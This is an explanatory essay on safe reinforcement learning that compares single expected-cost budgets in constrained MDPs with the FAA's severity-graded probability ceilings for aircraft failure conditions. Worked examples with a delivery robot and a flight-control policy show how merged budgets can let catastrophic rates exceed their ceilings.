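# Severity-graded probability tables and single cost budgets in safe reinforcement learning

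## Costs, budgets and severity classes

Aviation engineers sort the possible effects of a failure into severity classes, from minor to catastrophic. The rules set a maximum probability for each class, which drops steeply as the harm gets worse, and a design must meet all of these limits. Safe reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that trains software, by trial and error, to do a task well while keeping harm within limits. Its researchers usually set a single limit. They assign a number to every unsafe event and require the total over one run of the task to stay under a fixed figure on average.

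### A delivery robot

A robot that carries parcels around an office building is an example of an agent. Every couple of seconds it observes its situation through its sensors, acts by choosing a speed and a direction, and then observes the result. Its policy is the rule that turns an observation into an action, or into probabilities for the possible actions. An episode is one delivery round, starting and ending at the mail room. The robot receives a reward of 1 for each parcel that arrives, and training changes the policy to increase the expected total reward, which is the average over very many rounds.

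That reward does not depend on whether the robot scuffs a wall, breaks a vase or injures a person on its way. The designer could subtract a penalty for each of these, but Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give two reasons against it. First, the designer cannot work out before training which penalty will produce the desired level of safety. If the penalty is too small, the robot will be reckless, and if it is too large, the robot may learn nothing. Second, a fixed penalty ignores the harm done during training, even if it eventually leads to safe behaviour. They propose giving the agent a separate cost at each step, a number for unsafe events, and having the designer set a budget, which is a limit on the expected total cost of an episode.

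### One cost and K costs

The usual mathematical form of this idea is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next, and a reward. The constrained version adds a cost $c_t$ at each step $t$ and a budget $d$:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big]\le d .$$

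Here $\pi$ is the policy, $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over episodes in which the agent follows $\pi$. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven ways of writing a safety constraint and describes this one as among the most popular.

Nothing in the mathematics requires the cost to be a single number. Write $J_r(\pi)$ for the expected total reward and $J_k(\pi)$ for the expected total of the $k$-th kind of cost. With $K$ kinds the problem becomes

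$$\max_{\pi}\ J_r(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_k(\pi)\le d_k\quad\text{for every } k=1,\dots,K .$$

*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) defines the CMDP in this general form from the start, with each cost representing a different kind of unsafe behaviour or resource use. In the robot example, $K = 3$, with separate costs for scuffs, vases and injuries. A policy is acceptable only if it satisfies all three inequalities, so scuffing fewer walls than the budget permits does not increase the budget for injuries.

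A designer who wants one budget must first merge the three costs. The crudest way is to add them. A weighted sum first multiplies each cost by a fixed weight, say 1 for a scuff, 10 for a broken vase and 1,000 for an injury. The single constraint $w_1J_1+w_2J_2+w_3J_3\le d$ then replaces the three separate ones.

### When a budget amounts to a probability

A ceiling limits a probability or a frequency, while a budget limits a sum of assigned costs. The two correspond when each event has a cost of 1 and everything else has a cost of 0, because the expected total cost of an episode is then the expected number of events in it.

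An expected count is still different from a probability, but Wachi and colleagues give an inequality relating the two. The probability that an episode contains at least one unsafe step is never larger than the expected number of unsafe steps. For rare events, the two are nearly equal. Suppose a delivery round has 1,000 steps and each kind of accident has the same small chance at every step, independently of the others.

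| Event | Chance per step | Expected number per round | Probability of at least one per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scuffed wall | 0.002 | 2 | 0.865 |
| Broken vase | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 0.0952 |
| Injured person | 0.000001 | 0.001 | 0.0009995 |

The two columns differ widely for scuffs but by only one part in two thousand for injuries, so a budget of 0.001 on the injury cost effectively caps the probability of an injury at one in a thousand per round. If a round lasts half an hour, a ceiling of 0.002 injuries per hour becomes a budget of 0.001 per round.

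Even when injuries are rare, their expected number can be much larger than the probability of any injury, because several can happen in the same round. If the robot injures ten people in one round out of a thousand and nobody in the others, the expected count is 0.01 per round and the probability of any injury is 0.001. The same difference arises when a single accident lasts for many steps and each step adds 1 to the cost. A robot that scrapes along a wall for thirty steps has a cost of 30 for one accident. In both cases the expected count is still an upper bound on the probability, so a designer who budgets the count errs on the side of caution.

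Discounting also prevents a direct comparison between a cost budget and probability ceilings. Many definitions of the CMDP multiply the cost at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, with $\gamma$ slightly below 1. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning in robots and other physical systems, points out that this gives later violations less weight. With $\gamma=0.99$, an injury at step 500 counts for about 0.0066 of an injury at the start. Lim and Yoo (2026), in *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism*, note that many safe-learning tasks nevertheless set the limit on the undiscounted sum over an episode. The undiscounted sum is the version to use for a comparison with ceilings.

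Some costs are not counts. *OmniPiano* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark where simulated robot hands play the piano, lets a designer score a violation by whether it happened, by the proportion of the hand's joints or motors involved, or by how far the motion went past the permitted range. Adding up scores of the last kind combines how often violations happen with how severe they are, so nobody can recover a probability from the total.

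The CMDP can reproduce a table of ceilings almost exactly if each event has a cost of 1 and each kind of event has its own budget. It cannot do so with a single unweighted total, because under a budget of two events per round, a robot that averages two scuffs and a robot that averages two injuries both pass. In *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) similarly criticize the usual limit on expected cost because it counts infrequent severe events the same as frequent mild ones.

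### Multipliers

Training algorithms are good at maximizing a single number but can't directly enforce an inequality constraint, so designers usually turn the constraint into a penalty that they keep adjusting. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) illustrates this with a self-driving car that earns money for every trip and pays a fine for every collision. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer sets a fixed fine at the outset, whereas in constrained reinforcement learning, the designer sets an acceptable collision rate and the fine rises until the car meets it.

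That fine is the multiplier, or Lagrange multiplier, usually written $\lambda$. Kushwaha and colleagues describe it as the price of violating a constraint and give the rule for updating it:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda + \alpha\,(J(\pi)-d),$$

where $\alpha$ is a step size and $\lambda$ never goes below zero. Say the robot has a budget of 0.1 broken vases per round, the multiplier starts at 0, and $\alpha$ is 10. At first the robot breaks 0.6 vases per round, so the multiplier rises by 10 × 0.5 to 5, and each broken vase now takes 5 off the reward. The robot becomes more careful and breaks 0.3, which pushes the multiplier to 7. At that price a vase is worth seven parcels. If the rate then drops to 0.05, below the budget, the multiplier eases back to 6.5.

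With $K$ budgets there are $K$ multipliers, and at any moment the agent is maximising reward minus a weighted sum of harms, $r_t-\sum_k\lambda_k c_{k,t}$, where $c_{k,t}$ is the $k$-th cost at step $t$. Each $\lambda_k$ adjusts separately, so if injuries exceed their budget, the penalty for an injury rises and the penalty for a scuff need not. If the designer has already merged the costs, there is only one multiplier, and the penalties are $\lambda w_1$, $\lambda w_2$ and $\lambda w_3$. Training can raise or lower them together, but their ratio stays fixed at 1 to 10 to 1,000. Training therefore won't correct a robot that injures people too often but stays within its total budget.

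### Mixed policies

The best policy under a budget is sometimes a mixed policy, one that picks at random between two or more policies. Suppose the robot has only two routes through the building. On the fast route it delivers 10 parcels per round and breaks 0.3 vases on average; on the slow route it delivers 6 and breaks none. With a budget of 0.1 vases per round, always taking the fast route would exceed the budget, and always taking the slow route would leave it unused. If the robot instead takes the fast route with probability 1/3 each round, it breaks 0.1 vases and delivers 7.33 parcels per round on average.

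No fixed multiplier makes that mixture the only optimal policy. The fast route delivers 4 more parcels but breaks 0.3 more vases, so the break-even multiplier is 4/0.3, about 13.3. At any lower multiplier the robot always goes fast and exceeds the budget. At any higher one it always goes slow. At exactly 13.3 both routes score 6, and so does every mixture, including those that exceed the budget. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog essay, calls the belief that the right multipliers reduce a CMDP to an ordinary decision problem the "scalarization fallacy". It also shows a two-action simulation in which the policy reacts faster than the multiplier and keeps swinging from one extreme to the other. Algorithms can still use multipliers, but they have to control how fast the policy and the multiplier change.

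*Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (*Operations Research*, 1989) proved that, for a broad class of finite problems with long-run average costs, $K$ constraints never require the agent to randomise in more than $K$ states.

The mixture keeps the robot above within its budget on average, but in every third round the robot takes a route with three times the permitted rate of breakage. Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026), in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, object that a CMDP accepts optimal solutions that combine rare catastrophic behaviour with frequent, overly cautious behaviour. *Physical AI* likewise warns that an expected budget guarantees nothing about an individual run. Separate budgets do not solve this, since each of them is also an average. An injury budget limits the average number of injuries per round but not how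 they cluster, though it does prevent the robot from offsetting more injuries with fewer scuffs.

### Many costs in theory, one in practice

Researchers have had the version with $K$ costs since at least that 1989 article. They rarely use it in experiments, out of habit, and the Safety Gym paper is an early example of that habit. Ray and colleagues define the CMDP with a list of costs and thresholds, and their software reports a separate cost for each kind of unsafe object. But in their own experiments they "fold all safety requirements into a single constraint", with a cost of 1 for any unsafe interaction.

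Work from 2026 also mostly uses a single cost and a single limit. Lim and Yoo write their CMDP this way. Xu and colleagues distinguish four kinds of physical safety, including avoiding collisions between hands and protecting an injured finger, but each of their tasks uses one kind and one limit. Moghimi and Ávila Pires start from a vector of limits but then use a single constraint "for simplicity", and their comparison with earlier methods uses a benchmark budget of 25 per episode. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026), which presents a method for learning from recorded data, includes several costs as an extension of its main construction. Extending such methods to several costs is often easy on paper, and Moghimi and Ávila Pires call it straightforward. But without experiments on the extension, it remains unclear how well a method would keep within a very small budget alongside a large one.

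There are also practical reasons to use a single cost budget. *CORMA* (Ni, You and colleagues, 2026), which gives each constraint its own budget, reports that different constraints can pull the same network parameters in inconsistent directions. For methods built on the Transformer, the architecture behind most language models, every additional constraint also lengthens the input and slows the agent down. The paper's safety test resembles a table of ceilings. It divides each total cost by its own budget and uses the largest result to judge the policy, so a good score on one constraint cannot hide a failure on another.

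Choosing between $K$ ceilings and one budget means weighing what the designer loses by combining the ceilings against the training effort and forgone reward that $K$ budgets entail. The table is not necessarily the better choice. If the weights measure harm correctly, a single budget lets the designer direct effort wherever it prevents the most harm, and a separate ceiling for each class can restrict that allocation.

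## The aviation table: four severity classes and their probability ceilings

Section 25.1309 of the US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) design rules covers nearly all the systems of large airplanes, from the autopilot to the hydraulics. It requires a catastrophic failure condition to be "extremely improbable", a hazardous one "extremely remote" and a major one "remote". The FAA's Advisory Circular 25.1309-1B, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), gives a numerical probability ceiling for each term. The circular has no legal force, and a manufacturer may propose another way of complying.

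### The classes

The ceilings apply to failure conditions rather than to broken parts. A failure condition is an effect on the airplane, its occupants or people nearby that one or more failures or errors contribute to. Vincent (2021), in *Understanding ‘one in a billion’ in aircraft system safety assessments*, gives the example of losing all cockpit displays while flying on instruments. Many combinations of faults could blank the displays, all of which count towards the same failure condition. Before calculating anything, engineers work out what would happen if each of the airplane's functions stopped or malfunctioned, and put every resulting failure condition in a severity class.

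| Class | Effects, any one of which is enough | Term | Ceiling per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins; slightly more work for the flight crew; some physical discomfort for passengers or cabin crew | Probable | 10⁻³ |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins; significantly more work or some discomfort for the flight crew; physical distress, possibly injuries, among passengers or cabin crew | Remote | 10⁻⁵ |
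| Hazardous | Much smaller margins; a flight crew too distressed or overloaded to do its job reliably; serious or fatal injuries to a small number of people outside the flight crew | Extremely remote | 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the airplane | Extremely improbable | 10⁻⁹ |

Below these is a class with no safety effect, such as a dead entertainment screen, which has no ceiling.

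A failure condition can be hazardous without injuring anyone, because it leaves the crew unable to fly accurately. The delivery robot's costs included only harm that had already happened, but an aviation engineer would also assign a severity class to the loss of its emergency brake.

The line between hazardous and catastrophic is blurry, even though the probability ceiling drops a hundredfold there. In the circular, "multiple fatalities" means two or more, yet a hazardous condition may also kill a small number of people. During the consultation on the definitions, Transport Canada argued that any death should make a condition catastrophic. The FAA rejected this in its final rule, *System Safety Assessments* (2024), because the change would have broken with industry practice and with the European definition. The FAA had itself proposed a note under which a "small number" of deaths meant one,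 but dropped it when Boeing, Airbus and others called it too restrictive. Manufacturers have drawn the line differently depending on the size of the airplane and of the fleet, and the FAA still accepts this, so a failure condition likely to kill two passengers might fall under either ceiling.

### The ceilings in hours of flight

One in a billion per hour is hard to picture. Suppose a manufacturer builds 1,000 airplanes of one type, and each flies 3,000 hours a year for 25 years. That makes 75,000 hours per airplane and 75 million for the fleet. One failure condition exactly at its ceiling would then occur this often on average:

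| Class | Per airplane lifetime | In the whole fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 75 | 75,000 |
| Major | 0.75 | 750 |
| Hazardous | 0.0075 | 7.5 |
| Catastrophic | 0.000075 | 0.075 |

These figures fit the verbal definitions in the rule. A remote failure condition may occur several times in the lives of a number of airplanes, here 7.5 times in ten airplanes. An extremely remote one may occur a few times in the whole fleet. An extremely improbable one is not expected to occur at all.

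The limits are approximate, each "on the order of" a power of ten. The FAA accepts calculated results up to twice the figure for major conditions and three times the figures for hazardous and catastrophic conditions, which gives 2×10⁻⁵, 3×10⁻⁷ and 3×10⁻⁹ per flight hour. It may accept a larger factor for very small probabilities in individual cases. The FAA allows these margins because data on component failures are seldom precise enough for an exact comparison.

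Manufacturers don't have to calculate anything for minor conditions. The rule has no requirement for this class, and the FAA regards current large airplanes as meeting the 10⁻³ ceiling because their makers follow common industry practice. Even for major conditions, a good service history or a qualitative assessment is often enough. The table has four ceilings, but engineers do most of the detailed calculations for the two most severe classes.

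All the figures are averages over the flights of an airplane type. An engineer normally calculates the probability of the failure condition on a flight of average length and divides it by the number of hours, so 2×10⁻⁹ on a four-hour flight becomes 5×10⁻¹⁰ per hour. An average can hide concentrated risk, as it did with the delivery robot's mixed policy. The FAA prevents one form of this by requiring the engineer to divide by one hour, however long the flight lasts, if a failure condition matters only in one phase of flight, such as landing. A landing failure with a probability of 8×10⁻⁹ per flight therefore counts as 8×10⁻⁹ per hour and fails, whereas dividing by the full length of a ten-hour flight would give 8×10⁻¹⁰ and let it pass.

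### Where one in a billion comes from

An appendix to the circular traces 10⁻⁹ back to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that the airplane's systems caused a tenth of them. The Concorde standard therefore limited the total probability of all catastrophic failure conditions to 10⁻⁷ per flight hour, without setting a limit for any single condition.

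Adding up the probability of every hazard turned out to be onerous and somewhat impractical. The regulators then assumed that an airplane had no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions due to its systems, and gave each an equal share of the total:

$$10^{-6}\times\frac{1}{10}\times\frac{1}{100}=10^{-9}\ \text{per flight hour}.$$

These inputs are rough estimates and assumptions. Vincent starts from about four accidents per million hours in the 1970s. A tenth of that is 4×10⁻⁷, which Vincent lowers to 10⁻⁷ because the objective was meant to improve on the record. Regulators assumed a hundred conditions to avoid having to add up the probabilities of each one. If they had assumed a thousand, the ceiling would be 10⁻¹⁰.

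Neither account includes a similar calculation for the other classes. Vincent describes a principle of proportionality, by which regulators fixed the ceiling for the worst outcome, noted that failures of no consequence need no ceiling, and defined classes in between. Ceilings that differ by a factor of a hundred from one class to the next fit that principle, but a factor of fifty would also fit.

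### A ceiling for each failure condition

The present rule keeps the equal share and drops the total. It requires that "each catastrophic failure condition" be extremely improbable, and it uses the same form for hazardous and major conditions. It doesn't limit how many of them an airplane may have. If a class contains $n$ failure conditions with probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_n$ per flight hour, all within the ceiling $c$, then the expected number of events per hour in that class is

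$$p_1+p_2+\dots+p_n\le n\,c .$$

With a hundred catastrophic conditions at the ceiling, the total is 10⁻⁷, as the British regulators intended. The expected number of catastrophic events in the fleet of 1,000 airplanes would then be 7.5, although each condition contributes only 0.075. With 300 conditions the total is 3×10⁻⁷. If each of the 300 also used the full tolerance of three, every condition would still pass, but the total would reach 9×10⁻⁷, close to the rate of severe accidents from all causes that the derivation started with.

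A faithful translation of the rule into a CMDP would therefore have a budget for each failure condition, possibly hundreds instead of four. A designer who wants only four budgets has to limit the total for each severity class, as the Quantitative Risk Norm does for automated driving. Merging the classes into a single budget departs further from the rule.

Engineers do add probabilities within a single failure condition. In an FAA example, seven combinations of failures can each cause the same catastrophic condition on a 2.5-hour flight. Their probabilities add up to about 2.2×10⁻⁹ per flight, or 8.9×10⁻¹⁰ per flight hour, just below the ceiling for catastrophic conditions.

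The boundaries between failure conditions matter because an engineer who split one condition in two could give each half the full probability ceiling. Defining failure conditions by their effect on the airplane makes such splitting harder to justify. The FAA also expects engineers to consider failure conditions in combination, since several minor or major ones occurring together can be hazardous or catastrophic.

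### From Concorde to the 2024 rule

Before the 1950s, according to Vincent, airplane systems were simple and self-contained, and the failure of one seldom affected another. The automatic landing systems of the early 1960s had many more connections and dependencies. Regulators found their older, prescriptive rules too constraining for such systems and began to set objectives in terms of probability. The Concorde standard already had the four classes of today's table, and the British Civil Airworthiness Requirements adopted them.

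The FAA put probability terms into section 25.1309 in 1970 and attached numbers to them in *System Design Analysis* (1982). That document sorted an airplane's functions into only three categories: non-essential, essential and critical. Failure conditions from the loss of an essential function had to be improbable, on the order of 10⁻⁵ or less. Those from the loss of a critical function, one the airplane needs for continued safe flight and landing, had to be extremely improbable, on the order of 10⁻⁹ or less.

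The essential category covered both the major and hazardous classes of the British requirements, so a failure that injured some passengers had the same nominal ceiling of 10⁻⁵ as one that killed a few. The FAA expected worse effects to have a lower probability, but its staff and the manufacturer agreed on the figure case by case.

Its next revision, in 1988, implied an intermediate "severe major" category. European regulators meanwhile kept "hazardous" as a separate class. The FAA added that class to the US rule only in August 2024, effective 26 September, when the probability values were about fifty years old. It kept the values used for Concorde on the grounds that the safety of airplane systems in service continues to be acceptable.

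That record is evidence for the whole method, and the numbers are one part of that method. The record doesn't show how safe airplanes would be if their makers had to satisfy only the table.

### What a passing number leaves open

The most important requirement outside the table is that no single failure may be catastrophic, whatever its probability. Suppose a design contains one part whose failure would destroy the airplane, with a failure rate of 10⁻¹⁰ per flight hour. This design breaks the rule even though the rate is a tenth of the ceiling. In a second design, the same disaster happens only if two independent parts both fail during a one-hour flight, each with a probability of 10⁻⁵. The combined probability is again 10⁻¹⁰, but this design can pass. The two designs would count equally against a budget on the expected number of disasters.

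The FAA allows a narrow exception for failures that any knowledgeable, experienced person would agree won't happen, but it forbids using probabilities to reach that judgement. Relying on a single very small probability is risky because if the estimate of 10⁻¹⁰ is wrong by a factor of a thousand, nothing else in the first design protects the airplane. The second design also depends on its estimates, and on the independence of its two parts, but it can survive the failure of either part.

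Additional limits apply to latent failures, which nobody detects when they occur, such as a fault in a backup system that sits unused until the next inspection. In the example with seven combinations, the total probability is within the ceiling, but three combinations break these limits. One includes a latent fault that can persist for 1,000 hours and has a probability of 4×10⁻³ of being present, above the permitted 1 in 1,000. In the other two, the latent fault is rare enough, but once it is present, the remaining failures that could complete the disaster have a combined probability above the limit of 10⁻⁵ per flight hour.

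These extra limits protect an airplane that is already flying with a hidden fault. Its passengers face a much higher risk than the fleet average, and limiting the average does little to protect them. Critics of expected-cost budgets in reinforcement learning similarly object that limiting the average cost does little to limit the cost of individual episodes.

A catastrophic failure condition can have a calculated probability that meets the 10⁻⁹ ceiling and still be unacceptable if experience indicates that it can happen. The FAA treats a passing calculation as some evidence of compliance, but it may not be enough. The FAA's probability values are meant to help evaluate "statistically controllable" contributors to a hazard, alongside engineering judgement, and the agency states that they are not accident-rate goals or expectations.

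The FAA does not require a probability estimate where it considers one impractical. Its final rule exempts certain flight-control jams from the ceilings for this reason, and a separate rule requires the airplane to remain able to fly and land safely after such a jam. The circular also describes numerical estimates of crew error as not currently feasible.

### Equipment failures and the errors of a learned policy

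The table suits equipment that breaks at random. Engineers can estimate a pump's failure rate from service records for the period after early defects have shown up and before the pump wears out, when the rate is steady. If two pumps fail independently, engineers can multiply their failure probabilities to find the chance of losing both.

The FAA distinguishes such failures from errors, which are mistakes by the crew or maintenance staff, or in requirements, design or implementation. An error may cause a failure. A mistake in a program is present in every copy from the first flight, and every copy goes wrong when given the input that triggers the mistake. Three computers running the same program therefore offer no protection against it. The FAA's definition of a single failure accounts for this by including any set of failures that an applicant cannot show to be independent.

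A policy that no longer changes after training has the same weakness. It might steer the wrong way in some rare combination of wind and traffic, and it would do so on every airplane that met that combination. One can still define the probability of this failure per flight hour as how often the combination arises. But that frequency depends on weather and traffic as much as on the policy, and it may change when an airline opens a new route.

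It is also impractical to measure such a small probability directly. If dangerous errors arrive at a constant rate $r$, the chance of seeing none in $T$ hours is $e^{-rT}$. To conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below $r$, a tester needs this chance to be at most 0.05, so $T$ must be at least about $3/r$. For a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, that means three billion hours of representative flying without a dangerous error. For 10⁻⁵, the ceiling for a major condition, 300,000 hours would be enough.

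Aviation handles errors in software and complex electronics mainly through development assurance, a planned process of finding and correcting mistakes in requirements, design and implementation until there is adequate confidence that the system meets its safety objectives. Engineers check that the requirements are complete and correct, then verify that the design meets them. For software, the FAA recognises the industry standard DO-178.

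A program whose malfunction could be catastrophic still needs more demanding checks than one that could cause only a minor condition, but its developers don't have to calculate the probability that a bug remains. The FAA was already worried about software errors in digital equipment in 1982, and the current circular accepts that exhaustive testing may be impossible for complex systems.

This method is harder to apply to machine learning, and regulators were still working on a solution in late 2026. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) told a conference in September that the behaviour of learned systems may be hard to describe fully through requirements passed down from one level of design to the next. In November 2025, EASA had proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI that assists people or works alongside them. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory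 proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) lists supervised and unsupervised learning within their scope. Bailey (2025), in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*, reported plans for a second proposal in 2026 to apply the framework to each domain of aviation. EASA proposed a third issue of its guidance in June 2026, but its September paper mentions reinforcement learning only as an emerging technology for discussion. In that paper, EASA asks for evidence in proportion to the risk, with a clear link to the existing safety assessment, and insists that AI cannot lower safety expectations. In the United States, the FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* describes systems that learn as a new challenge for assurance. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) still found uncertainty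 about how to certify them with confidence.

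## What happens when the aviation table becomes one budget

Suppose a designer wants to train a flight-control policy under the four aviation ceilings but has only one cost and one budget. To simplify the arithmetic, suppose also that each ceiling limits the total for its severity class, although the FAA applies it to each failure condition separately, and that the classes are exclusive. An event that starts as extra work for the crew and ends in a crash then counts once, as a catastrophe.

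Let an episode be one hour of flight, and let $p_k$ be the expected number of events of class $k$ in that hour. The ceilings $t_k$ are 10⁻³ for minor events, 10⁻⁵ for major ones, 10⁻⁷ for hazardous ones and 10⁻⁹ for catastrophes. At such low rates, $p_k$ is almost the same as the probability of at least one event. A policy complies with the table if $p_k\le t_k$ in all four classes, which means that the utilisation of each class, $p_k/t_k$, is at most 1. For example, a policy with 5×10⁻¹⁰ expected catastrophes per hour has a utilisation of 0.5 in that class.

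### Counting every event as 1

The simplest cost is 1 for any event in any class. If the budget is to leave room for every compliant policy, it has to be at least the sum of the ceilings:

$$10^{-3}+10^{-5}+10^{-7}+10^{-9}=0.001010101 .$$

Minor events contribute 99% of this figure, but the budget doesn't reserve that share for them. A policy that causes 0.001010101 catastrophes per hour and no other events also meets the budget, even though its rate is about a million times the ceiling for catastrophes. An airplane under its control would last 990 hours on average, or about four months at 3,000 hours a year.

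A trained agent would probably not crash as often as the budget allows, because a crash ends its chance to earn more reward. In that case the reward protects the passengers and the budget adds nothing. A constraint is useful when the reward favours dangerous behaviour, but this budget would then let the agent exceed the catastrophic ceiling by a factor of up to a million.

If the designer lowers the budget to 10⁻⁹, catastrophes stay within their ceiling, but the fleet of 1,000 airplanes can expect only 0.075 minor events over its lifetime, a millionth of the 75,000 the table allows. A budget of 10⁻⁶ lets catastrophes reach a thousand times their ceiling and limits minor events to a thousandth of theirs. For any budget $d$ between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻³, catastrophes can reach $d/10^{-9}$ times their ceiling, and the allowance for minor events is cut by a factor of $10^{-3}/d$. The product of these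 two factors is always a million, so the designer can only choose how to divide the error between the two classes.

### Weights that protect every class

A weighted sum can do much better. With a weight $w_k$ for each class, the constraint is

$$w_1p_1+w_2p_2+w_3p_3+w_4p_4\le d .$$

A policy might use the whole budget on one class. If all its events are of class $k$, it satisfies the constraint whenever $p_k\le d/w_k$, so the constraint guarantees the ceiling for class $k$ only if $d/w_k\le t_k$. This condition is also sufficient. No term of the sum can be negative, so $w_kp_k\le d$, and hence $p_k\le d/w_k\le t_k$.

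Every weight must then be at least $d/t_k$. Larger weights reject more policies without making the guarantee any stronger, so the least restrictive choice is $w_k=d/t_k$. Dividing the constraint by $d$ gives

$$\frac{p_1}{t_1}+\frac{p_2}{t_2}+\frac{p_3}{t_3}+\frac{p_4}{t_4}\le 1 .$$

If a minor event has a weight of 1, a major one 100, a hazardous one 10,000 and a catastrophe 1,000,000, and the budget is 10⁻³, then the four utilisations (each class's probability divided by its ceiling) must add up to no more than 1. An agent that satisfies this constraint therefore cannot exceed the ceiling for any class.

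A single budget rules out many policies that comply with the table. A policy at 90% of every ceiling complies, but its four utilisations add up to 3.6, and the budget allows only 1. A policy that uses the same share of all four ceilings passes only if that share is at most 25%.

Wachi and colleagues call one constraint a conservative approximation of another if every policy that satisfies the first also satisfies the second. The sum of utilisations is a conservative approximation of the table, as is any weighted sum that guarantees that all four ceilings are met.

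Raising the limit on the sum from 1 to 4 lets every compliant policy pass, because four utilisations of at most 1 can't add up to more than 4. But it also accepts a policy with a catastrophic rate of 4×10⁻⁹, four times the permitted rate, and no other events. A limit of 2 still rejects the policy at 90% and accepts one with twice the permitted rate of catastrophes.

A factor of four is small compared with a factor of a million, and it is close to the factor of three that the FAA tolerates for catastrophic conditions. But the FAA allows that margin because the data are imprecise, whereas a policy that used its entire limit of 4 on catastrophes would actually cause them at four times the permitted rate.

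The designer can also distribute the excess unevenly. Suppose the constraint multiplies the catastrophic utilisation by 0.97 and each of the others by 0.01, and limits the total to 1. The multipliers add up to 1, so every compliant policy still passes, and catastrophes can't exceed 1.03×10⁻⁹ per hour. But any one of the other classes may reach a hundred times its ceiling, so the fleet that could expect 7.5 hazardous events in its lifetime might have 750. This may suit a designer who cares almost exclusively about the worst class, but it leaves little control over the other three.

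### The triangle and the rectangle

With only two classes, the difference between the rules can be shown on a graph, with the rate of minor events on the horizontal axis and the rate of catastrophes on the vertical axis. The policies that comply with the table fill a rectangle that extends from zero to each class's ceiling, 10⁻³ for minor events and 10⁻⁹ for catastrophes.

A limit on a weighted sum has a straight boundary. When the sum of utilisations is limited to 1, the boundary runs from the ceiling on one axis to the ceiling on the other, so the accepted policies form a triangle that covers half of the rectangle of compliant policies. The single budget rejects the compliant policies in the other half, including any that use more than 50% of each ceiling.

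The designer can move the line outwards until it touches the far corner of the rectangle, where the utilisations sum to 2. The triangle then contains the whole rectangle but has twice its area, and the two extra pieces consist of policies that break one of the ceilings. Changing the weights tilts the line, which makes one of those pieces longer and the other shorter, but no straight line can match the rectangle's corner.

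For more classes the gap widens quickly. If the axes show utilisations, the compliant policies fill a square, a cube or a higher-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. Let $V_K$ be the share of the cube for $K$ classes in which the utilisations add up to at most 1. Fix the last utilisation at $s$. The others must then add up to at most $1-s$, which leaves a smaller copy of the shape for $K-1$ classes, with a volume of $(1-s)^{K-1}V_{K-1}$. Adding up the slices gives

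$$V_K=\int_0^1(1-s)^{K-1}V_{K-1}\,ds=\frac{V_{K-1}}{K},\qquad\text{so}\qquad V_K=\frac{1}{K!}.$$

The stricter limit accepts 1/2 of the cube for two classes, 1/6 for three and 1/24 for the four in the aviation table. The FAA requires no calculation for minor conditions, and a designer who left them out would have three classes, so the limit would accept 1/6 of the cube. With all four classes, the looser limit of 4 accepts a region more than ten times as large as the cube, and compliant policies occupy about 9% of that region.

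These fractions measure combinations of rates. Real policies are not spread evenly over the cube, so the fractions do not give the chance that the constraint rejects a real policy. A policy at 70% of the minor ceiling, 10% of the major one and 5% of each of the others has a sum of 0.9 and passes. If only one class ever comes near its ceiling, the summed constraint restricts the designer little. It restricts the designer much more when several classes are near their ceilings together, and how much reward is lost depends on the task.

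### Weights as exchange rates

The weights 1, 100, 10,000 and 1,000,000 come from the ceilings. A designer who started from the harm might choose different weights. For illustration, that designer might judge a major event to be ten times as bad as a minor one, a hazardous event a hundred times as bad, and a catastrophe a thousand times as bad.

With these weights, the budget must be 1,000 × 10⁻⁹, or 10⁻⁶, to hold catastrophes to 10⁻⁹ per hour. To admit every compliant policy, it must instead be the weighted sum of the ceilings, 10⁻³ + 10⁻⁴ + 10⁻⁵ + 10⁻⁶ = 1.111×10⁻³. The table shows the highest rate each class could reach on its own under each budget.

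| Class | Weight | Ceiling | Highest rate, budget 10⁻⁶ | Highest rate, budget 1.111×10⁻³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 1 | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁶ (a thousandth of the ceiling) | 1.111×10⁻³ (1.1 times) |
| Major | 10 | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁷ (a hundredth) | 1.111×10⁻⁴ (11 times) |
| Hazardous | 100 | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁸ (a tenth) | 1.111×10⁻⁵ (111 times) |
| Catastrophic | 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁹ (the ceiling) | 1.111×10⁻⁶ (1,111 times) |

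The strict budget keeps minor events a thousand times below their ceiling because the ceilings fall by a factor of 100 from one class to the next, while the weights rise by a factor of only 10. Over three steps, this tenfold difference grows to 1,000. The designer could remove the mismatch by using weights derived from the ceilings, but a catastrophe would then count as a million minor events, even if nobody believes it is a million times as bad.

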